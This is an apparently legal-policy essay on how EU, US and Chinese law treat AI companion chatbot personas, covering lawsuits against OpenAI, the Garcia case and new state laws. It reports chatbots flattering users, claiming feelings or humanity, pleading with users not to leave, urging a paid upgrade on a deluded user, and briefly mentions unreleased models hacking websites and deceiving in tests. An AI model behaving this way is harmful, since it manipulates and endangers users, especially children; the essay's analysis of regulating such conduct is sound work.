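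Several new DFA rules on advertising and prices would apply to the friendly sales pitch. Article 11 would require influencers to label each promotion as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The DFA defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. A famous AI character might fit that definition, but a private assistant talks to one person and relies on that person's trust rather than on popularity, so its sponsored advice would probably remain subject to the ordinary rules on hidden advertising.

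Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation. An assistant could not use a profile of someone's depression to target them with a sponsor's product. Loneliness doesn't in itself count as such data. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. The assistant could still advertise a dating service to a user because he said he was lonely, if it labelled the advertisement and didn't otherwise manipulate him.

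Article 13 would bar a company from using profiling to set a personal price for someone it knows with reasonable certainty to be vulnerable, if doing so is reasonably likely to cause harm. Companies would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, but the company behind a companion app may already know because the user has told the character.

### Does the EU need new law?

Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms the Act would target. They have a point, because the UCPD can already cover hidden advertising, chatbots' false claims to have feelings, and pleas to stay when a user tries to cancel. The Commission's review of consumer law also found the present directives relevant and necessary, though it identified gaps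 and legal uncertainty.

Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but says it hasn't stopped the spread of such design, because regulators must prove unfairness through complex assessments. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) similarly consider the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement insufficient. They argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. No European ruling has addressed a persona under unfair-practices law, which is consistent with their view but could also mean that authorities had other priorities. In that case, a new law would change little unless the Commission used its enforcement powers.

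ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the category of addictive design itself. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading books or watching television. The chatbot trials give the objection some support, since they found small average effects and no clinical diagnosis of addiction. But consumer law has never required proof that a practice makes customers ill in order to find it unfair.

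The complaint about vague wording is harder to answer. Many people watch television for longer than the 93 minutes a day that the average Character.AI user spends on the service, so it is hard to say whether that much use is excessive. But chatbot users, unlike television viewers, often say when they want to stop. A rule based on whether the company's design kept people talking after they said goodbye would be easier to apply than one based on whether they talked too much.

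## How do US consumer protection agencies and courts treat a persona?

The main federal consumer law in the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is far shorter than the EU's. It has separate tests for deceptive and unfair practices and contains no blacklist. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and consumers can't sue under it. States have similar laws, and the most important lawsuits over chatbot personas rely on those.

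### Is "I miss you" deceptive?

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

If a chatbot tells users that it misses them, the company's best defence, as in the EU, is that reasonable adults don't take the words literally. That defence is weaker if the company targets a particular group, such as children, because the FTC then considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, and a child may well believe it.

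Materiality is easier to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, and the company's own tests may confirm it. If the company kept the line because fewer people cancelled after reading it, it can hardly argue that the line had no effect.

A case about advertising would avoid the question of what a machine feels. If a company's own tests show that its assistant tends to agree with users, and the company then markets the assistant as an impartial adviser, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the tests.

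### When is a persona unfair?

Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so it could cover a chatbot that flatters users or openly pleads with them to stay. Under the definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

Emotional harm often fails this test, because the FTC wrote in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact alone is not ordinarily enough. Sadness when a conversation ends would therefore probably not count, but self-harm would, as would months of fees that someone paid only because a character begged them not to cancel. The FTC can also add up small injuries across many people, which the European Commission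 does not allow under the AI Act.

The company will also argue that users can avoid the harm by closing the app, and many can. But dependence may develop gradually, and leaving may be painful by the time a user notices it. The 1980 statement supports the FTC here because it covers sellers who exploit an obstacle to free choice. One of its examples is undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as promoting a fraudulent cure to seriously ill cancer patients. A court might consider a lonely subscriber far less defenceless than those patients.

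The benefits a company can claim depend on what the FTC challenges. If the FTC challenges a whole companion persona, the company can point to users' enjoyment and to evidence that companions can relieve loneliness. It can claim much less benefit if the FTC challenges only the persona's pleas for users to stay, because the wellness app Flourish never used a manipulative farewell, which shows that an app can work without one.

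### What carries over from the subscription cases

The largest American dark-pattern case concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and made them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make Prime easier to decline and cancel.

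The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms, get informed consent before charging and offer a simple way to stop the charges. It gives the FTC more financial leverage than Section 5, which doesn't allow a fine for a first breach. In 2021, the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's quickest way to get refunds under Section 5.

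ROSCA could cover a companion that makes users argue with it before they can reach the cancel button. It is less clear whether it covers a single sad message beside a working button. In 2023 the FTC proposed requiring sellers to get a customer's permission before trying to talk them out of cancelling, but it dropped this requirement from its final "click to cancel" rule. The final rule would still have stopped companies from making customers interact with a chatbot to cancel if they hadn't interacted with one to sign up. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before companies had to comply.

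The subscription cases offer little guidance on an ordinary goodbye to a chatbot, because leaving a chat doesn't end a subscription. The Amazon case also produced no ruling on emotional appeals. The judge ruled before trial that Amazon had taken billing details without first disclosing the terms, but the case settled before anyone decided whether cancelling was too hard.

Two smaller cases involve something closer to a persona. In 2014 the FTC accused JDI Dating of sending new members messages from computer-generated profiles to make them buy memberships. JDI settled for about $616,000. In 2024 the FTC accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of sending fake messages that seemed to come from friends, then selling hints about who had written them. NGL settled for $5 million. In both cases, users allegedly thought a real person had written to them. The same reasoning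 would cover a companion that claims to be human to sell a subscription. It is less useful when the user knows the character is software and only its feelings are false.

### What the FTC has done about chatbots

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that Replika's maker used misleading testimonials, misrepresented research on the app's benefits and designed its companions to make users emotionally dependent. They also alleged that the companions promoted paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case in response.

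On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The answers could help the FTC establish what a company knew about its chatbot's behaviour.

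The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic focuses instead on security incidents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that it began in the summer, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links it to incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC also plans to make executives testify. The investigation follows a series of tests in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively.

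Curi's account does not cover how a chatbot treats people who are fond of it. The marketing documents could become relevant if the FTC compared the companies' safety claims with their chatbots' conversations, but there is no sign yet that it intends to.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, is much more directly about the persona. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which uses tests close to the FTC's, so it is a good guide to what a Section 5 case against a persona might look like.

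Florida alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic to draw users into longer conversations, which provide training data and encourage people to buy more expensive subscriptions. In its main example, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he was close to a mathematical breakthrough and told him that he needed a paid subscription to work out his theory more fully. He bought one immediately. According to a former OpenAI safety researcher who later examined the chat logs, ChatGPT flattered Brooks in 91% of their exchanges and agreed with him in 86%.

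Brooks's purchase is legally useful because it connects the flattery to a financial loss. Proving that OpenAI designed the flattery to encourage purchases is harder, since the GPT-4o episode suggests that training can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone planning it. But Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI merely should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state also counts users' data as payment, so its case includes people who use the free version.

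Florida argues that ChatGPT's human-like manner is both unfair and deceptive. It says the chatbot falsely presents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust and keep them engaged. It also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person pronouns. That claim is much broader, because nearly every chatbot would break the law if saying "I" were deceptive. A court could accept the argument about simulated emotions and reject the one about pronouns.

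Florida argues that users couldn't have avoided the harm because OpenAI made no effort to inform the public of the dangers. OpenAI could reply that it does publish warnings, or it could add clearer ones. Neither response would answer the argument that a dependent user may understand the danger and still find it hard to leave.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. On this theory, the harm comes from bad advice, and the persona makes people more likely to follow it.

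Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that Arizona accuses ChatGPT of sometimes discouraging teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks, and wants industry-wide rules. Some of the states' demands have little to do with personality. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models as well as $10,000 per violation.

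These are still allegations, but such cases can be very expensive. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks. State attorneys general also have an advantage over families who sue, because they can usually win by showing that a practice was likely to mislead people, whereas a family must show that the practice caused a particular injury.

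### Garcia v. Character Technologies: the facts alleged

The most detailed American ruling on a persona comes from the lawsuit Megan Garcia filed against Character Technologies after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts the facts as she alleged them, because a court must assume the allegations are true when a defendant asks it to dismiss a case before trial.

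Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. App stores rated the app as suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen. It told him that it loved him and asked him to stay faithful and not take a romantic interest in other women. Some of his conversations with another character were sexual.

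His mother said he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. He spent more time alone, left the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and believed social media was the cause.

His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home to it right away. The character urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

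Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who led the farewell study), and Google, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the company's model. Her claims included product liability, negligence, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's consumer law. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

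### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the entire case. Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies compared the case to earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. They had compared the app's characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing how the two were alike. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in a 2024 Supreme Court case, about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI. She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech.

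The judge therefore left the question open. Under her reasoning, a company that can show that its staff carefully chose what a character expresses has a stronger claim to free speech protection, but will find it harder to deny responsibility for what the character writes.

### Product defects and consumer law

The company also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would defeat the product liability claims. Florida courts don't treat ideas or words as products, but a state court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product in a case about the app's design. The court in Garcia's case took the same approach and held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it.

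The judge distinguished the characters' sexual content and remarks about suicide from design choices such as the lack of an age check and programming characters to use human mannerisms. Under that distinction, at least part of a persona counts as design. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, because the mannerisms included "Uhm" and stuttering, which reach the user as words. A company could argue that a character's "I love you" is expression, while a family could argue that the character's tendency to say it to everyone is a design defect.

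The consumer law claim also survived. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others presented themselves as licensed therapists. The judge found that both, if true, were deceptive conduct. But Garcia hadn't specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed, so the claim rested on her allegation that he thought the characters were real. The judge held that Garcia had properly alleged that the company's "anthropomorphic design decisions" had harmed Sewell.

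This is the closest an American court has come to treating a human-like persona as a deceptive practice. It applies most directly to children and to chatbots that deny being machines, and is less helpful to adults who became attached to a character they knew was artificial.

The court also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because she alleged that the company released the app knowing the risks, and it refused to dismiss her claim that the company had unjustly profited from Sewell's fees and personal data. But it dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at her son, not her. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or may encourage so many lawsuits that they destroy the AI industry. The first warning is easier to support, since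 Garcia still had to prove her allegations.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the character caused Sewell's death, whether its human mannerisms were a defect or whether its messages were protected speech. The May 2025 order doesn't bind the courts hearing the cases against OpenAI, although they may find it persuasive.

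The lawsuits may still have influenced the product. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and warns that it will close the platform if it can't find a suitable buyer. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also mentions serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

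The sale of Character.ai was not yet final in early December, although some headlines said the service had been sold. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports $24.7 million in cash, 21 million accounts, and opposition to the deal from state regulators. The bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.

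The buyer plans to keep the platform running and would receive users' characters and chat histories, except those of under-18s. Adults attached to a character would then have a new company controlling it and holding everything they had told it. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually acquires the assets without the seller's liabilities, so the new owner would be liable for how it runs the personas but probably not for how the seller ran them.

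### The four behaviours under American law

The hypothetical assistant's warmth is lawful in itself. Its readiness to agree with users is legally riskier if the company advertises the assistant as accurate or safe, because the FTC or a state could call the advertising deceptive. Agreeing with users could also be unfair if it leads them to follow dangerous medical advice, since injury to health clearly counts as harm under the unfairness test. Cheng and colleagues found that some users described a flattering chatbot as objective, which would help an agency argue that people can't easily avoid the harm.

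A chatbot's claim to have feelings is most likely to be deceptive when the chatbot also denies being a machine or when the user is a child. If the user is an adult who knows the chatbot is software, an agency would need evidence that reasonable people take the claim seriously and that it affects what they do.

When a user says goodbye, a persona's ordinary plea to stay probably doesn't cause substantial injury if it keeps them for less than a minute. The company faces more legal risk if the persona pleads when a subscriber tries to cancel, particularly if the plea makes it harder to cancel. A persona's false claim that the company will delete it if the user cancels could also be deceptive.

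The sales pitch is the easiest behaviour to challenge if a sponsor has paid for it and the assistant doesn't say so. Under the FTC's 2015 policy on disguised advertising, consumers must be able to recognise an advertisement. FTC staff applied this principle to chatbots in 2023, writing that people should know if a commercial relationship is influencing an answer. The First Amendment is unlikely to help the company, because it doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

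A pitch for the company's own paid plan is different, since users can usually see who benefits. It is still deceptive if the assistant gives a false reason to buy, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it told Brooks he needed a subscription to develop a theory that was worthless.

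## What do laws written for companion chatbots require of the design?

Under general consumer law, an agency has to argue from broad words such as "unfair". State legislatures have begun to write laws for chatbots, and a few name traits such as flattery. But most of the rules on personality protect only children, so companies remain largely free to choose the persona that adults get.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

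The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

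Whether California's SB 243 covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, whatever the company calls it. The hypothetical assistant is warm and says it misses the user, so it very likely qualifies if it can also carry a relationship from one conversation to the next. The exclusion for productivity tools wouldn't help the company, because its customers don't use the assistant *only* for work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that SB 243 may affect chatbots that were not designed for purely social use. A company could reasonably argue that a blunt assistant with no memory falls outside the law, so the persona helps determine whether the law applies.

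New York's newest law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, has a much broader definition. It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including the blunt assistant. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else, so almost no general assistant qualifies for the exemption.

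The New York definition fits survey evidence that people who seek companionship and support from chatbots mostly use general assistants. But it also covers tools that hardly anyone becomes attached to.

### Twelve state laws compared

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

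The New York law counted here is an earlier one from 2025, not S9051B. The state's attorney general enforces the 2025 law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

| Subject | Common approach | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Most laws cover human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
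| Design for all users | Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI | Washington also makes companies prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, which several states require only for minors |
| Minors | Companies must take reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for engagement and emotional manipulation, and usually offer parental controls | New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's have no extra duties for minors; Colorado and, in some cases, Georgia require companies to estimate age |
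| Crisis protocols | Companies must detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps if the signs are severe or repeated |
| Claims to be a licensed professional | Several laws forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals | Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and attorneys |
| Who may sue | In California, people injured by a violation | In New York, the attorney general |

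For adults, these laws mostly require notices and crisis protocols, which a company can add without changing the persona. A crisis protocol works only if the system recognises the crisis. Sewell Setzer's last question to his chatbot was about coming home, and a detector screening for explicit talk of suicide could have missed it.

For minors, most states require companies to take reasonable measures, but Connecticut forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of writing almost anything, so a cautious company might exclude minors altogether.

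### Suing under SB 243

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must publish its details. They must also take measures against sexually explicit material when they know a user is a minor. SB 243 does not restrict a chatbot's flattery, claims to have feelings or pleas for the user to stay.

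SB 243 is better known for letting individuals sue. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can ask for a court order, legal fees and damages. Damages are the greater of the person's actual loss or $1,000 per violation, so a user can recover money even when the harm is hard to value. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, this provision drew attention because the claims could be large. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each day without a required notice as a separate violation, one user's claim for a year would be $365,000.

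Still, the user must connect the injury to a duty in SB 243. SB 243 doesn't forbid an assistant from begging users not to leave, so a subscriber who kept paying because of the begging couldn't use this provision. A family would have a stronger claim if the company had no crisis protocol and a referral might have prevented the injury. SB 243 also leaves other legal claims intact, so the family could add product liability claims like Garcia's.

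### California's new rules on personality

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates chatbot personality. The legislature named it "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office.

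From July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with users under 18, among other things:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them
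- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

By default, the company must also turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit is generous, since the average Character.AI user spends less than two hours a day on the service.

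A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Independent audits come later, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from them until 2032. That probably exempts most companies that make only companion apps.

Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue for them, but the bill sets no $1,000 minimum for damages, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors don't face that limit and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A system prompt that told a chatbot to act "codependent" with children could therefore triple the maximum penalty, as evidence of intent.

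SB 1119 may also leave a six-month gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties would probably end on 1 January, when California laws usually take effect. Most of the new duties begin six months later.

### What New York forbids for under-18s

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Some concern plainly dangerous content, such as sexually explicit material or encouragement of suicide, drug abuse or secrecy. Another covers maximising engagement at the expense of safety guardrails, and most of the others describe features of an ordinary companion persona.

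The chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions. This applies to fictional characters too, including a role-playing vampire that EU law might excuse. An assistant that plays Abraham Lincoln for a pupil's history project could break the same rule. The chatbot also may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure, so even "I'm your tutor" is risky.

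S9051B also restricts personal opinions and emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them. If a child asks which of two opening sentences is better, the assistant can presumably say that the second is clearer but not that it likes the second more. The restriction on emotional appeals is more important because it covers chatbots pleading with users not to leave. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave and make them feel guilty. Noggle considers this kind of unwarranted guilt manipulative.

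New York's rule against "flattery or sycophancy" has no qualifier like California's "excessive", and it is the only rule in either state that names sycophancy. A neutral-sounding chatbot can still be sycophantic, so the rule covers behavior that a rule about praise could miss. But S9051B defines neither word. The Future of Privacy Forum asks, in an example that Brinsa quotes, whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or forbidden flattery.

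A chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response to what they wrote. New York's 2025 law had treated such questions as one of the traits that define an AI companion. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

S9051B's limit on memory is the hardest to defend as written. The chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might break the law by using the earlier remark to warn the child. California's rule on memory and the proposed EU KIDS Act both make an exception for information necessary for the child's safety, but S9051B does not. There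 is also little evidence that memory makes people more attached to chatbots.

A single sentence may violate S9051B, because it covers design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that one stray sentence isn't a design feature. If a court disagreed, full compliance might be impossible, since models tend to sound human even when not asked to. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

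### Adults get the child's version by default

S9051B defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18. A company can't avoid the restrictions by never asking users their age, because it may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a known minor. Users of unknown age therefore get the restricted persona.

Having a user click a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough to verify their age, although the company may accept a user's word that they are younger. The company must offer more than one way of checking age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires otherwise.

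An adult in New York who refuses the age check will therefore get an assistant that can't flatter them, claim to miss them or use what they confided last week. S9051B could change more adults' chatbots than any of the twelve earlier laws, even though its purpose is to protect children. California is less strict because a company can rely on age information from the user's device or app store. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the main child protections to everyone.

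### China's rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft covered services for the public in mainland China that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating. A general assistant with a strong persona could fit that description.

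The draft barred companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies offering emotional companionship had to give users an easy way to exit, stop promptly when asked, and not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. These rules protected adults as well as children. A chatbot that answered a goodbye with "No, you're not going" would have been an obvious target, but a wistful "You're leaving already?" might not have counted as obstruction.

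The regulator and four other authorities adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must follow the wording of these measures rather than the draft's. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures took effect on 15 July, set limits on how models behave and make providers liable for breaches. Providers must assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

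This gives Chinese officials information about a persona before the public uses it. Their aims also go beyond consumer protection. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists national security and the public interest alongside citizens' rights. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Fudan University, 2026) names emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent.

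### Can a state restrict a chatbot's flattery?

American courts usually uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the law is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. A ban on a chatbot's opinions is clearly a restriction of this kind. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns.

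New York could reply that it is regulating a product's design, and the judge in Garcia's case would not assume that a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts decide that it is speech, they may uphold some of the twelve restrictions and strike down others. The state has an obvious interest in preventing a chatbot from falsely telling children that it is human. I can't see an equally good reason to forbid it to tell a 17-year-old which novel it prefers.

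The state can also point to a June 2026 federal appeals court ruling that upheld Ohio's social media restrictions for minors. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, sharply criticizes that decision as the product of a moral panic. The ruling is only a partial precedent, since restricting children's use of a platform is different from telling a company what its own chatbot may say.

A closer threat may come from a suit against another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice sued to block the Act in November 2026. S9051B borrows the Act's rules on checking age. If the court blocked those rules, S9051B would fall back on its own standard, but challengers could use NetChoice's argument against that standard as well. Law360's *NetChoice Sues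 To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* describes another suit over compulsory warning labels, in which NetChoice argues that companies can't be forced to deliver a state's preferred message. Companies could try that argument against chatbot notices too.

### Privacy and lost help

Age checks burden adults, who have to prove their age to get the ordinary product. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a New York employers' memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected to the risks to privacy and security. Deleting the information immediately reduces these risks, but it can still leak during the check. The memo also objected to letting individuals sue for punitive damages, which the version that passed doesn't allow.

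Critics also fear that children will lose useful tools. The Business Council warned about access to education, and Tech:NYC says companies might restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. In California, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 for a similar reason. He argued in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by preventing them from using it.

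Supporters can answer that S9051B restricts features, not access. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet by a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, emphasises features that simulate companionship. A chatbot tutor can correct an essay without claiming to care about the pupil. This answer is convincing for fake feelings but much less so for the peanut allergy. It also leaves out children who find some comfort in a caring reply, though nobody knows how much they would lose.

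### Different state rules and Washington

California judges a company by whether it took reasonable measures, while New York judges it by what the chatbot wrote. Brinsa concludes that one compliance programme would have to meet two different tests. The company could apply the stricter rule everywhere or change the persona according to where the user is. New York's S9051B doesn't cover users who are physically outside the state, so with the second approach, a New York teenager's chatbot could remember more about them while they were visiting New Jersey.

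Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes an analyst who thinks other states may copy either model next year and who considers several of New York's categories broad or undefined.

A federal law could replace these rules with a single standard, but in late October 2026 Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, proposed in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

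In an executive order of December 2025, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to Congress that would override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Trump asked that the proposal spare child safety laws. That exception should help California and New York, although a company could argue that S9051B goes beyond child safety because it also changes the chatbot for adults who won't prove their age.

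### The same assistant for an adult and a child

The table applies the state laws to the hypothetical assistant. The column for adults assumes that the company has established the user's age.

| Behaviour | Adult | Minor in California, from July 2027 | Minor in New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is warm and agrees by default | Allowed | Company must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and encouragement of emotional reliance | Flattery and sycophancy banned, but not a friendly tone |
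| Says it has feelings and misses the user | Mostly allowed, if the company discloses that it is AI | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Banned |
| Pleads when the user says goodbye | Mostly allowed | Company must take reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | Banned as an emotional appeal |
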